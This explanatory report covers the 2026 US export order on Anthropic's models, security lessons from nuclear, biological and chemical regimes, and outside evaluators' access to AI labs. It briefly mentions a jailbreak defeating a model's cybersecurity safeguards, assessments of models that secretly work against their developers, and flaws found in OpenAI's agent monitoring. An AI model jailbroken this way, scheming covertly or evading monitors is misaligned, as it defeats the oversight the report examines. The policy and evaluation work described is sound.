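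Even if the danger was as serious as Sacks said, the order didn't fit it well. A jailbreak works just as well for an American criminal as for a foreign spy. Mythos 5 already ran without the cybersecurity safeguards that the jailbreak was meant to defeat, so the finding was not new evidence about the risk from its users. Suspending only Fable 5, for everyone, would have dealt with the reported problem and let defenders keep using Mythos 5. But the order was based on export law, which deals with foreign people and places, so it had to be written in those terms.

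### How access to a model could count as an export

The order was lawful only if Commerce could establish each step of an argument that Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* examines:

1. BIS may send a company an "is informed" letter, which tells it privately that it now needs a licence for a particular kind of export. The requirement applies immediately, with no public consultation.
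2. The letter needs a legal basis. Lutnick cited a power to set interim controls on emerging technology essential to national security, and a power to require licences where there is an unacceptable risk of diversion to military intelligence.
3. The model has to be an item that export law covers, such as technology or software.
4. Someone has to export it. Sending it abroad is the ordinary case. A **deemed export** takes place inside the United States, when somebody releases controlled technology or source code to a foreign person. The law treats this as an export to that person's home country.
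5. For a foreign user in the United States, answering a prompt therefore has to "release" the model's technology.

BIS had already used the first step to block sales of advanced chips to China. The last step is the weakest. Suppose two Canadians in San Francisco use Fable 5. One works at Anthropic and handles the weights, while the other is a customer who asks the model to correct some code. Giving the employee the weights is probably a release, because it gives access to the technology itself. The customer receives only the corrected code, not the weights, the architecture or the model's source code.

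Commerce's earlier statements support the customer's position. In a 2016 rule, BIS said that potential access to technology alone is not a release, because it reveals nothing. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) adds that BIS opinions from 2009, 2011 and 2014 treated remote use of cloud software as outside export control, and that all three were still on the agency's website. In January 2026 the House passed the Remote Access Security Act, which would bring remote access under export law. The bill would be largely unnecessary if Commerce already had that power.

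Commerce's best reply is that Fable's answers do transfer some of the technology if a foreign laboratory can train a rival model on enough of them, a process called distillation. Harvard Law Review compares this with object code, the form of a program that a computer runs. The rules on deemed exports exclude object code, even though an engineer can sometimes work back from it to the source code. The comparison favours the customer, but not decisively, since Anthropic itself has complained that foreign laboratories extract its models' abilities by querying them.

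Rozenshtein distinguishes three things that Commerce might be controlling, and each would affect different people.

| What counts as the controlled technology | Who would need a licence to cover them | Difficulty for the June order |
|---|---|---|
| The weights | Foreign employees who handle them | Customers never receive the weights |
| Dangerous answers, such as a working exploit | Foreign users who get such answers | A ban on all use is justified only if the filters can't be trusted |
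| Any use of the model | Every foreign user | BIS had long treated remote use as outside export law |

Controlling dangerous answers comes closest to addressing the government's concern. Export law defines technology to include information needed to develop or use a controlled item, and an exploit might qualify. But the letter applied the licence requirement to the models and didn't mention particular answers. Its worldwide scope was also a problem, because the military-intelligence provision names specific countries, which do not include Canada.

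### The AI Diffusion Rule

Commerce would have had a stronger legal case on the weights if it had been enforcing the AI Diffusion Rule, which BIS issued in January 2025 under the previous administration. That rule added the weights of certain advanced closed models to the list of controlled items. Under such a listing, letting a foreign employee handle the weights could have required a licence whether or not weights counted as technology.

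The Trump administration announced in May 2025 that it would not enforce the rule. The listing still formally existed when Lutnick wrote to Anthropic, but his letter didn't rely on it. According to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), a new rule formally removed the listing on 19 November 2026. The old rule would not have restricted customers' use of the models anyway, because it covered weights but not answering prompts.

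The November rule controls remote access to computing power by controlling chips. An exporter needs a licence to send advanced chips to a data center that provides more than a set amount of computing power to companies based in China, Macau or countries under a US arms embargo. Because the chips physically cross a border, sending them is clearly an export. Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) notes that if a foreign data center can't or won't supply enough information about its customers, the exporter is presumed to know of the prohibited use. The rule leaves open whether using a finished model is an export.

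### A lawsuit that ended without a ruling

Legion LegalTech, a San Jose company that makes software for lawyers, sued the government in Washington on 23 June. Anthropic was not a party to the suit. Some of Legion's developers were Canadians working from Canada, and CNA's *Legal tech firm sues US over order limiting foreign access* reports that the company called the harm from the order "immediate, irreparable, and existential". Legion argued that the order went beyond the powers Congress had given the government, and asked the court to set it aside.

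*Legal Tech Co. Drops Suit After Anthropic Embargo Is Lifted* (Sawicki, 2026) reported on 7 July that Legion had dropped its case after the government withdrew the order. The case ended without a court deciding whether answering a prompt can be an export, so the government could make the same argument again. Legion's chief executive, Arthur Rothrock, had asked what would stop the government from doing the same to a company like OpenAI, according to Business Standard's *AI startup sues US over export curbs on Anthropic's advanced models*.

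When Kessler was asked how the government could get the next laboratory to cooperate with the voluntary testing in the June executive order, he said companies now knew BIS had "tools at our disposal". On the day of the second letter, OpenAI announced that, at the government's request, it would release its GPT-5.6 models to a small group of partners first.

When the government uses a power against one company by private letter, people may also suspect its motives. The government had blacklisted Anthropic earlier in the year, after the company refused to let the military use its models for domestic surveillance or fully autonomous weapons. In that separate dispute, a California judge found unlawful retaliation (Kelley, 2026, *Judge rules Anthropic supply chain risk designation was ‘illegal and baseless’*), while an appeals panel sided with the Pentagon (Law360, *DC Circ. Denies Anthropic's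 Security Risk Suit Against DOD*). Neither ruling establishes why Lutnick acted in June. If he had published criteria that applied to every developer, outsiders could have checked whether he treated Anthropic like the others.

### Something the holder can check

The order made access depend on nationality, but Anthropic didn't know its users' nationalities. If the company had hurriedly added a check that wrongly passed one in a thousand of 100 million foreign users, 100,000 people would still have got through, and each case could have been a violation. These figures are invented, but they show why a company facing criminal penalties would rather turn off the service than rely on a check that mostly works.

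Checking each account holder's passport would not have been enough. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* points out that many requests come through other companies' software or from automated agents. Anthropic may know which company holds the account but not who sent a request through that company's software. OpenAI checks identity for Daybreak, but before granting access and for far fewer people.

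The second letter based access on membership of a listed organisation instead of nationality. Anthropic could match the list against its accounts, and nobody had to sort staff by nationality because the exemption included foreign employees. For Fable, the company trained a new classifier with the government's help. The classifier checks the request itself, which Anthropic always has, and blocks the technique in Amazon's report more than 99% of the time. It also wrongly flags ordinary coding work more often.

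### Exemptions and a way back

While both models were off, safety didn't depend on how carefully people outside Anthropic used them, but nobody could use them to repair software. It was fairly easy to foresee that US agencies, allied testers, and the staff who would have to fix the safeguards would need an exemption. Rozenshtein warned that barring foreign employees might exclude some of the researchers the government was relying on for a solution. Their exemption came two weeks later. A list prepared in advance could have preserved these groups' access from the first evening, even if the government still wanted to suspend public access immediately.

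The first letter explained how to apply for a licence but set no end date. In Office of Rep. Liccardo's *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations* (2026), four members of Congress from both parties asked Lutnick what criteria he would use to lift the requirement, how long the decision would take and who would make it. Without those criteria, a company doesn't know what it has to fix and can only negotiate. The members also asked whether he had tested other developers' models against the same standard.

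Anthropic made some useful commitments in the negotiations, promising the government earlier access to new models and their safeguards, and faster notice of serious jailbreaks. Engadget's *US government allows Anthropic to redeploy its Mythos and Fable AI models* (2026) reports that Lutnick lifted the ban after the company agreed to "proactively detect and address security risks". That wording is too vague for another developer to know what would end a similar order.

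An emergency order under the FRONTIER Act could last longer than the order on Anthropic's models, which lasted 18 days, but it would at least have an expiry date. Even after Mythos 5 partly returned, its users had little certainty of keeping access, because Lutnick reserved the right to change the list of approved organisations "at any time".

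## How mandatory controls have worked for nuclear, biological and chemical materials

Companies have restricted access to powerful AI models for only a few years, while the US government has restricted access to nuclear weapons for decades, to dangerous germs since the 1990s and to dangerous chemicals since the 2000s. Official inquiries have described in detail how some of these controls failed. Because inquiries follow failures, they are better evidence of how controls fail than of how often they fail.

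### What RAND found in other industries

*Governance Approaches to Securing Frontier AI*, written for RAND by Mitch, Malone and colleagues (2025), compares seven US compliance regimes. They cover chemical plants, nuclear reactors, the electricity grid, health records, payment cards, classified information held by contractors, and other sensitive defence information. Each regime consists of security requirements, a body that sets them, checks on whether companies meet them, and penalties for those that don't. The paper also draws on an eighth regime, FedRAMP, which approves cloud services for federal agencies.

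They identified four elements that a regime needs, and found that companies complied less when any of them was weak.

| Element | What it involves | An example of weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Institutional capacity | Legal authority, staff and expertise | The office that enforces health-privacy law lost 30% of its investigators between 2010 and 2023, while breaches and complaints rose |
| Requirements | Standards for what to protect and how well | The government left its cybersecurity guidance for chemical plants unrevised for more than a decade, and some plants no longer found it relevant |
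| Verification | Audits, inspections, scans and reports | Defence contractors vouched for their own security until a 2019 audit found that some lacked basic measures such as a second login factor |
| Enforcement | Fines, loss of a licence or contract, public disclosure | Before 2005 the electricity industry's own body could not penalize companies, and some did not fully follow its standards |

The evidence is most consistent on verification. The health department also relied at first on organisations to assess themselves. When it later audited a sample, it found that many lacked basic safeguards for electronic records. Most of these organisations may have been honest, since a busy manager can sincerely believe that a control is working when it isn't. Outside checks can fail too. Some of the scanning tools used to check companies that handle payment cards missed known flaws, so companies with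 serious weaknesses received certificates.

Flexible rules require more judgment than precise ones. A precise rule is easy to follow and check, but one security expert told the researchers that companies may do only what the rule lists and assume they are secure. A flexible rule sets a goal and lets each site decide how to reach it. For example, a university that keeps dangerous chemicals in one building can lock that building instead of fencing the whole campus. But someone has to judge whether the lock is enough, so a flexible rule depends more on the care taken by the people who write the security plan and the inspector who approves it.

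Mitch and colleagues could not establish which regimes protected best, because little data on security performance is public. Their findings are therefore good evidence about what makes companies comply, but much weaker about how many thefts compliance prevents.

### Six nuclear missiles that nobody checked

The US military forbids anyone to work alone on a nuclear weapon and checks that the people who do this work are reliable. These rules guard against one careless or disloyal person, but in August 2007 several crews in a row made the same mistake.

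On 30 August 2007 a B-52 bomber flew from Minot Air Force Base in North Dakota to Barksdale in Louisiana with 12 cruise missiles under its wings. None was supposed to have a warhead, but six had nuclear warheads. The Defense Science Board's *Report on the Unauthorized Movement of Nuclear Weapons* (2008) traces the error to a late change. Staff at Minot had replaced one set of six missiles in the movement plan with another whose parts were closer to expiring, but they did not update the documents that crews used in their daily work. The crews therefore collected the original set, which still had its warheads.

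The missiles look the same from outside whatever they contain, so four groups had to verify the contents in turn: the crew that opened the storage building, the crew that towed the missiles, the aircraft's crew chief and the flight crew. None did so properly. According to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *The Nuclear Wake-Up Call*, the flight crew inspected only the harmless one of the two sets. The aircraft then stood at Barksdale for nine hours with the weapons on board. The Barksdale crew collecting the missiles followed the procedure and found the warheads.

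The number of required checks can overstate the protection they provide. The four groups at Minot did not fail independently, because they all believed that the missiles were harmless. Suppose, using invented rates, that each group misses a warhead one time in ten. If the groups failed independently, all four would miss it one time in 10,000. But if everyone shares such a belief on one move in a hundred and nobody looks, the chance that all four checks fail is at least one in a hundred, and a fifth group with the same belief would not bring the chance below that.

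The checks had weakened over several years, mostly because people wanted to save time. The first crew needed about 45 minutes to verify everything in the building before other work began, but crews had started attaching the trailer during the check. Staff had once marked harmless missiles with orange cones and placards on several sides, but by 2007 they used a single sheet of paper. Some crew members did not think the instruction to "verify" the contents meant they had to look at them.

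The Air Force had also stopped requiring a signed handover, with serial numbers, each time a bomber weapon passed from one crew to another. It still required one for the warheads of its land-based missiles. A signed handover is harder to complete without looking at the weapon, although it doesn't make anyone more conscientious. A laboratory could similarly ask whoever approves a request for model weights to enter a detail that they can learn only by examining the request.

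Inspectors had not noticed the shortcuts. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Nuclear Inspections Lacking* reports that some inspections required a base to prepare only one aircraft, and that General Larry Welch, who led the inquiry, told the Senate their scope was "too thin". Senior officials had received warnings for at least a decade that attention to nuclear work was declining. Several headquarters had once had a general working mainly on nuclear matters, but the most senior person doing so was now a colonel. B-52 and weapons-handling crews typically estimated that they spent 5% to 20% of their time on the nuclear mission.

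After the flight, the U.S. Air Force checked its entire stockpile and relieved commanders of their posts. The Defense Science Board recommended bringing back signed handovers and storing nuclear weapons separately from harmless missiles, but warned that better procedures alone could not prevent another incident. A follow-up review more than three years later found progress but also serious remaining problems. Kristensen's *Defense Science Board* reports that the review recommended fewer inspections of bomber and missile units. The Air Force had needed more thorough inspections, not necessarily more of them.

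### The anthrax letters and Bruce Ivins

In September and October 2001, letters containing anthrax spores killed five people in the United States and made 17 others ill. The Department of Justice's *Amerithrax Investigative Summary* (2010) concludes that Bruce Ivins, a microbiologist at the US Army's infectious disease institute in Maryland, acted alone in sending them. Ivins died by suicide in July 2008, before prosecutors charged him, so the case never went to trial.

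Anthrax was already a "select agent", the legal term for germs and toxins that could pose a severe threat to public health. But the National Academies' *Comparison of the Material in the Letters with Samples* explains that the 1996 law governed mainly transfers between laboratories. A laboratory that kept anthrax without transferring it did not have to report it, so the government had no full list of who held anthrax when the letters arrived. The FBI had to work out which laboratories had the strain used in the letters, and collected 1,070 samples from 20 of them.

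In 2007 investigators concluded that the spores came from a flask called RMR-1029, which Ivins had created and maintained. Access restrictions helped them because few people had been able to reach the flask. Investigators ruled out Steven Hatfill, a scientist who had come under public suspicion in 2002, because he had never had access to the rooms that held it. A restriction that fails to prevent a crime may therefore still help to identify who committed it and clear innocent people.

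A committee of the National Academies, which advise the US government on science, found that the scientific evidence alone could not settle where the anthrax came from, according to the Virtual Biosecurity Center's *Review of the Scientific Approaches Used During the FBI's Investigation* (2011). The FBI's collection of samples was probably incomplete. Laboratories had sent two samples of each stock, but the FBI tested only one, which made it harder to judge how reliable the tests were. The FBI replied that the committee had not reviewed the traditional detective work, The Washington Times (2011) reported. The case against Ivins therefore rests on both the science and the detective work, and the science is less conclusive than the Justice Department's summary suggests.

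The evidence that Ivins was poorly screened is stronger than the evidence that he was guilty. A panel of mostly psychiatrists, authorized by a federal judge, concluded that his decades of mental health problems should have barred him from working with dangerous germs, Lawfare reports. He had not disclosed his illness on medical forms, but the panel found that anyone who pursued the information could have found it in his medical record, according to Good Morning America. The military gave him a security clearance in September 2004, three years after the letters. It did not require periodic reinvestigations until 2009, CBS News reports. The screening still depended on Ivins being honest and on officials being careful enough to follow up.

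Congress closed the gap in the transfer rules in 2002 by requiring laboratories to register the select agents they possess and requiring people to get government clearance before they can work with them. Since 2012, laboratories that hold the most dangerous agents, including anthrax, have also had to assess whether each person is suitable and keep monitoring them. The monitoring addresses the risk that someone changes after the first check, but it relies on supervisors and colleagues to notice and report the change.

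### What happened when the chemical program expired

The Chemical Facility Anti-Terrorism Standards (CFATS) applied to sites that held large enough amounts of high-risk chemicals. More than 89 million people in the United States live or work within two miles of such sites, according to figures that Mitch and colleagues cite. The program set 18 security goals, such as deterring theft and controlling access. Each site wrote a plan to meet them, and government inspectors reviewed the plan and visited the site. The government also checked whether people with access to the chemicals had links to terrorism.

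CISA's *Chemical Security Quarterly* (2023) announced the 10,000th compliance inspection under the Chemical Facility Anti-Terrorism Standards (CFATS) in January 2023. CISA, the federal cybersecurity agency, ran the program until its legal authority expired on 28 July. The House of Representatives had voted 409 to 1 to extend the program for two years, but senators blocked a motion to consider the bill, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The CFATS Sunset and Its Implications for Chemical Security* (2023).

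Chemical Facility Security News' *CFATS Lapse Impacts* (2023) reports CISA's account that, each month, the lapse caused the agency to miss about 160 inspections and left it unable to vet about 9,000 names. CISA could also no longer require a site to put security measures in place. Two years later, Mitch and colleagues still described the program as unenforceable.

It is hard to measure how much security declined. Companies could keep their existing guards and fences, and many had their own reasons to do so. But inspections had been the government's main way of checking whether sites complied, so after July 2023 it could not easily tell whether they still did. The evidence from before the lapse is also limited, because the count of 10,000 inspections measures the program's effort rather than the number of thefts it prevented.

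The clearest lesson for AI is that if a security law has an expiry date, its restrictions can end without anyone deciding that they are unnecessary. Security would then be voluntary for companies again.

### Why organisations miss warnings

Matthew Bunn and Scott Sagan disagreed in 2004 about the dangers of adding guards, but later co-wrote the American Academy of Arts and Sciences guide to insider threats. They collected cases from nuclear sites, armies, banks and other organisations, and found that people often saw warning signs but had reasons not to act on them.

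Their most detailed example is Nidal Hasan, a US Army psychiatrist who killed 13 people at Fort Hood in Texas in 2009. Hasan had defended suicide bombing to colleagues for years. But removing an officer was slow and difficult, and his colleagues knew he would soon move to another base. All his formal evaluations were positive. Two offices of a counterterrorism task force knew he had exchanged emails with a suspected terrorist, but each thought the other was monitoring his messages.

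Bunn and Sagan also cite a study of insiders who sabotaged computer systems, 97% of whom had already worried a supervisor or coworker. This figure makes prevention look easier than it is, because the study started with people who had committed sabotage and can't show how many harmless employees had also worried someone. A company that investigated everyone who seemed troubled might mostly investigate innocent people, who would then have reason to hide their problems.

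Frequent false alarms can also lead people to ignore real ones. In 2012 an 82-year-old nun and two other protesters got through four fences at Y-12, a US nuclear weapons site in Tennessee. They reached the wall of a building that held enough uranium for thousands of weapons. A new detection system had been producing ten times as many false alarms as the old one, and the cameras that guards needed to check them had been broken for months. Guards inside the building heard the protesters hammering and assumed it was construction work.

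Tests at the same site had been unreliable for years before 2003. The security contractor told its guards up to three weeks in advance which buildings a mock attack would target. The contractor received "outstanding" scores and $2.2 million in bonuses. An AI company that pays a vendor for passing announced tests would give the vendor the same incentive.

A two-person rule can fail even when everyone follows it. In 2004 thieves stole £26 million from the Northern Bank in Belfast, where two managers had to open the vault together. The thieves took both managers' families hostage and forced the two men to help. Prosecutors later charged one of them with taking part willingly, but he was acquitted. An attacker who knows in advance who will approve a request for model weights can likewise threaten both the requester and the approver. A laboratory can make this harder by choosing the approver at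 random after the request.

Bunn and Sagan recommend removing bad security rules, rewarding people who report problems and making good security convenient, rather than answering every failure with another rule. They cite one security expert's rough guess that at least 30% of the security rules in any large organisation are pointless or harmful. Pointless rules teach staff to treat all the rules as optional. Bunn and Sagan also quote Eugene Habiger, a former commander of US strategic forces, who said that good security is "20 percent equipment and 80 percent culture". Nobody could measure those percentages, but Habiger had worked under some of the strictest access rules in the world and still thought that most of security depended on people's attitudes.

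### Do the lessons apply to model weights?

A stock count can reveal the theft of a nuclear warhead because the warhead will be missing. Copying a model's weights leaves the original in place, so counting the authorized copies can't reveal an extra one on someone else's computer. The count is still useful because it helps the holder identify what to protect.

Anthrax is a closer comparison for AI models than a warhead is. Scientists regularly took small amounts from RMR-1029, a flask of anthrax spores, for research, and the National Academies note that a very small volume would have been enough to grow more. A thief could have taken a few drops without noticeably changing the amount in the flask. Nuclear stock counts are also less reliable than they seem. Bunn and Sagan write that in some thefts of nuclear material, nobody had noticed anything missing.

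People also use AI models far more often than they move nuclear weapons. Crews at Minot would not spend 45 minutes on a check before an occasional move, so nobody will spend that long on each of the millions of requests a model receives every day. Software has to check those requests. Most people can use a model without handling its weights, so a company can reserve slow, careful checks for the rare occasions when someone needs to copy the weights.

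Software can block the next step until a check is complete, whereas at Minot nothing physically prevented a crew from towing missiles that nobody had verified. But people can misconfigure software and then stop paying attention, as Anthropic did when its biological classifiers were off for contractors for eleven months. The lesson about inspections therefore still applies, though inspectors should test what the software blocks as well as ask whether staff follow the procedure.

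The military cases are too favorable a comparison for AI companies, which face commercial competition. Air Force crews cut corners to save time even though the Air Force had no rival trying to sell a better product. An AI company that expects a competitor to release a model next month has a stronger reason to do the same. The rules for electricity, chemicals and payment cards are a better guide because they apply to businesses that also have to control their costs. Mitch and colleagues found that common requirements can reduce the competitive disadvantage that Nevo described, provided that each company trusts that its rivals have to meet them too.

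An AI regulator would have a large advantage over most of the regimes that RAND studied, because it would have far fewer organisations to inspect. At one point the health-privacy office had just 60 investigators for more than a million organisations, or about one for every 17,000. With ten AI developers to cover, 60 inspectors would allow six for each company, enough to visit often and check more than paperwork. Hiring 60 people who understood the systems well enough to notice problems would probably be the harder task.

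## How anyone can tell whether a company complies

An AI company usually writes its own access rules, sets up the software that enforces them, reads the logs and decides what to tell the public. If nobody else can check this work, carelessness at any step can undo a rule without outsiders noticing. The company may not notice either. For eleven months, Anthropic didn't notice that contractors were using its models without biological classifiers. A rule that only the company can check therefore depends on the company's care, even if it requires little of the engineers it binds.

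### Four things an outsider might check

Suppose a company states that nobody can copy a model's weights without a second person's approval. The table shows four ways to check this.

| What to check | How to check it | What the check can miss |
|---|---|---|
| The rule exists | Read the company's policy | Software that doesn't enforce the rule |
| The software follows the rule | Inspect the settings and try to copy a harmless test file with one approval | Another route to the weights that nobody thought of |
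| The rule stops a capable tester | Hire skilled attackers to go after the weights | Attackers who are better than the testers |
| The company reports failures | Compare its public reports with its internal records | Failures that nobody recorded |

A company can pass one check and fail another. For example, Google had software that monitored certain data transfers, but Linwei Ding got around it by pasting text into a notes app. Anyone can read a published policy, but the other checks require the company's permission or legal authority, so most of the public evidence is about what companies have written down.

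### Grading the published policies

Stelling, Murray and colleagues graded the safety frameworks of 12 AI companies in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025). They drew up 65 weighted criteria, based on risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. For each company and criterion, they published a score, the relevant quotations and their reasoning, so readers can see the basis for each score.

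Anthropic scored highest, with 34%, and Cohere lowest, with 8%. The median was 18%. A company that matched the best existing commitment among the 12 companies on every criterion would score 54%.

The researchers wanted each framework to pair a measurable sign of danger with a measurable level of protection. For example, a company might promise to protect a model's weights at SL3, or stop development, once the model can help a novice make a biological weapon. An outsider could check whether the company kept that promise.

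Most companies promised something much looser. The median score was 21% on the part of the grading that includes security against theft. All 12 companies scored below 25% on defining how much risk they would accept, and they often used words such as "severe" without saying how they would measure severity. They tended to promise to develop protections later instead of naming them in advance, and most used phrases such as "may consider" for major steps like pausing development. An outsider often can't tell from such wording whether a company's newest model already requires stronger security, let alone whether the company has it.

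The grades are based on companies' documents, so a company with excellent security and a short policy would score badly. But seven of the 12 companies scored zero on involving internal auditors, which suggests that even their boards may lack an independent account of whether the rules work.

### How Anthropic's security commitments changed

Anthropic has rewritten its policy since Stelling and colleagues graded it. Version 2.2 of the Responsible Scaling Policy, from May 2025, committed the company to a security standard with a list of required controls, which someone with enough access could have compared with the company's systems. But it also excluded more insiders from the threats that the standard had to address.

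Version 3.0, from February 2026, dropped the list. Anthropic now publishes a risk report every three to six months, in which it describes its controls and argues that the remaining risk is acceptable.

Anthropic says it designed the policy to change as its understanding of AI risks improves. An advantage of the new approach is that the risk reports cover all of the company's models, including those it uses only internally. A thief could do as much harm with an unreleased model as with a released one.

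The disadvantage is that outsiders have less to check. In its February report, Anthropic concluded that its work passed "a societal cost-benefit test" because staying in its position lets it do beneficial things. A critic can disagree with that judgment but can't point to a required control that is missing.

Stelling and colleagues had already criticized some companies for weakening their commitments without clear justification, and several for measuring their risk relative to competitors, which could lower standards across the industry. Anthropic partly avoids the problem of relative measurement by estimating both the risk its systems add to that of other developers and the risk that would exist if every developer behaved as it does. Its change log helps with the problem of weakened commitments only if the entries are fair, and Anthropic listed the wider exclusion of insiders as a minor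 change.

A second Anthropic document, the Frontier Compliance Framework, has covered weight security since December 2025 and serves as the company's plan under California's SB 53. The scaling policy remains voluntary, so if Anthropic broke a promise that appears only there, it would probably not face a fine for failing to follow its SB 53 plan.

### METR's staff inside Anthropic

Checking whether a company's systems match its policies requires access to those systems. In October 2026 Anthropic gave six METR employees office space, company hardware and roughly the same access to internal systems as its own risk assessment teams, according to NDTV's *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push*. The METR employees can't see customer data, legally privileged information or the architecture of the models.

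Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) explains that the company wants to be accountable to the public but can't publish everything relevant to safety, because some of it would help malicious actors or competitors. Evaluators can examine that material and publish their conclusions. Anthropic can't veto the findings of the evaluator METR, though it can require cuts in narrow categories. METR may publicly object to a cut without revealing what was removed. Other evaluators have fewer rights. For example, SecureBio, a biosecurity non-profit, needs Anthropic's approval to publish.

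Anthropic and OpenAI reportedly wanted more control than this. The Indian Express' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews* cites two unnamed people who said that both companies were seeking strict editorial control over what evaluators published as late as 5 October. Anthropic replied that this did not accurately describe all of its discussions, and OpenAI said it was not seeking to approve the full text of reports.

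In a separate METR study, *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), the evaluators could state their main conclusions about risk freely, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence they had found most informative. Sam McCandlish, one of Anthropic's founders, accepted that the redactions make METR's work harder to check. He argued in a post reproduced by ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) that publishing the causes of the company's faster progress could give others a roadmap.

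His reason is plausible, since access restrictions are supposed to protect this kind of know-how. Readers then have to trust METR's judgment, which is still better than trusting Anthropic's, because METR has less to gain from a favorable answer. METR has also disagreed with the company. Its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) accepts that catastrophic risk from the company's models in mid-July was low, but finds it plausible that they had already crossed Anthropic's own early-warning threshold.

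An evaluator that relies on a company for money or access has a reason not to offend it. METR doesn't accept payment for its assessments, but AI companies give it access to models and free use of them, according to its *Our current approach to assessing risks of loss of control*. Anthropic pays Accenture, another of its evaluators. *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Anthropic itself thinks pooled or government funding would be better.

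Embedding evaluators also gives more people access to secrets, and attackers have stolen one of METR's API keys. Anthropic therefore keeps the team separate even from METR researchers who work with the company on other projects, according to Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic*.

These evaluators may not answer the question about copying weights. METR proposes to study whether models misbehave, whether AI agents could do serious harm undetected, and how much AI speeds up research. None of these topics centers on whether a dishonest employee could steal the weights. Anthropic says it hires other independent assessors to test its cybersecurity and makes documents from that work available, so a careful outsider would need to read those too.

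### OpenAI's four assessors

In September 2026 OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, also promised evaluators "employee-like access". On 16 November the company announced agreements with four organisations. The table draws on the terms quoted in thezvi's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*.

| Assessor | What it examines | Main limits |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models secretly work against their developers, and whether OpenAI would detect it | Four months; OpenAI must formally confirm what staff say, unless Apollo can establish it independently |
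| METR | Misbehavior in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, a kind of training by trial and reward | Narrower than METR's own proposal; the scope of a second assessment, of monitoring, is still open |
| Transluce | The quality and coverage of OpenAI's tests for misbehavior | Six weeks; no public results about models used only internally |
| Goodfire | What happens inside models during training | Its main audience is OpenAI's own researchers, though it will also publish findings |

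Apollo has some protection against censorship. OpenAI may ask it to remove confidential information, including evidence, but it may not request a removal just because a finding is unfavorable. Apollo can explain how a removal affects its conclusions and report when OpenAI refuses to confirm something.

The limits on whom assessors can talk to are more serious. Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reports that Apollo must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation with an employee the company hasn't approved in advance. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the AI safety group Nightingale, pointed out that none of the assessors can read the company's internal messages. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) adds that in many cases OpenAI approves each member of the assessor's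 team.

OpenAI replied that no standards exist yet for such assessments, that it expects to deepen the relationships, and that assessors can ask to speak to other employees. It is right about the standards, and four outside studies are clearly better than none. But thezvi notes that none of the four will check whether OpenAI follows its own safety practices and commitments. The assessors may learn a lot about the models without establishing who can copy them.

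### Officials who can demand answers, and employees who know them

An assessor sees what the company has agreed to show, while a government agency may be able to demand more. The US Federal Trade Commission, for example, can order companies to hand over documents when it investigates possible deception of consumers, which could include telling customers that a safeguard was working when it wasn't. Such an investigation isn't a regular inspection of weight security, however.

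California has sued OpenAI. According to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*, the state's attorney general, Rob Bonta, said the Hugging Face break-in was one of 80 incidents that showed a "loss of control". No court has tested these allegations yet. If the count is even roughly right, the public had heard about only a small share of the incidents.

Employees are often the first to know about a failure. Anthropic's staff can anonymously report possible breaches of its scaling policy, and the company promises confidentiality so that they can speak without fear of retaliation. This helps when managers don't know about a problem, but much less when they know and want to keep it quiet.

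OpenAI recently fired three safety researchers who had worked closely with the outside investigators of the Hugging Face attack. According to thezvi, the stated reason was that they had shared information inappropriately during an outside collaboration. Whether or not the company was right to fire them, their former colleagues now have a reason to say less to assessors. METR has proposed that evaluators be able to interview staff in private, which would help as long as the company can't later find out who said what.

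### RAND's four options for checking AI companies

Without a law, the company decides who checks it and on what terms. Mitch and colleagues compared security rules in other industries and set out four options for AI, rating each.

| Option | Who has to take part | Security achieved | Likely compliance | Burden on industry |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Government-enforced standards | Every developer of high-risk models | High | High | High |
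| Authorization for federal use | Developers that want to sell to the federal government | Medium | Medium | Medium |
| Industry certification | Developers that volunteer | Medium-low | Medium-low | Low |
| Self-regulation, with some government help | Nobody | Low | Low | Low |

Only the government-enforced option would include all four checks an outsider might make. Officials would review each company's security plan, inspect its sites and try to break into its systems. They would also require incident reports and protect employees who come forward. Authorization and certification would rely on automated scans, incident reports and periodic audits by outside firms, which are less likely to show what a skilled attacker could do.

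The ratings are the researchers' judgments about schemes that don't exist yet. The ratings depend largely on whether companies can stay out. A federal customer can set strict conditions, but a developer may turn down the contract if they are too strict. An industry body faces the same problem and has less to offer, although companies may follow rules more sincerely if they helped to write them.

Mitch and colleagues think strict government standards may be warranted if AI could cause catastrophic harm, and lighter schemes if the danger is more modest. The case for government standards seems fairly strong for the few models that can already break into real organisations, because only a handful of large companies would bear the burden. In the meantime, the government could offer developers its own penetration testing and staff vetting, which RAND includes under self-regulation.

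### Can a company follow every rule and still be insecure?

One objection to all written standards, including RAND's security levels, is that a company can follow a policy without being secure. It could have all 262 controls for SL3 in place and still lose its weights through a route they don't cover. It might also put its effort into producing documents for auditors instead of finding its own weaknesses.

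Testing by attack can distinguish a company whose protection works from one whose protection is only documented, because a tester who gets the model weights has shown that the protection failed. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 30% of companies have a serious hole in their security. If an audit of documents would find such a hole 10% of the time, a company that passes still has a 28% chance of having one. If skilled attackers would find it 80% of the time, a company that passes their test has an 8% chance of having one.

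METR and Redwood Research used this kind of test to find several new vulnerabilities in OpenAI's monitoring of its AI agents. They had not verified the company's fixes when CNA's *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review* appeared. A test should therefore include a second attempt after the repairs. Unlike the guards at Y-12, the company shouldn't know the targets in advance.

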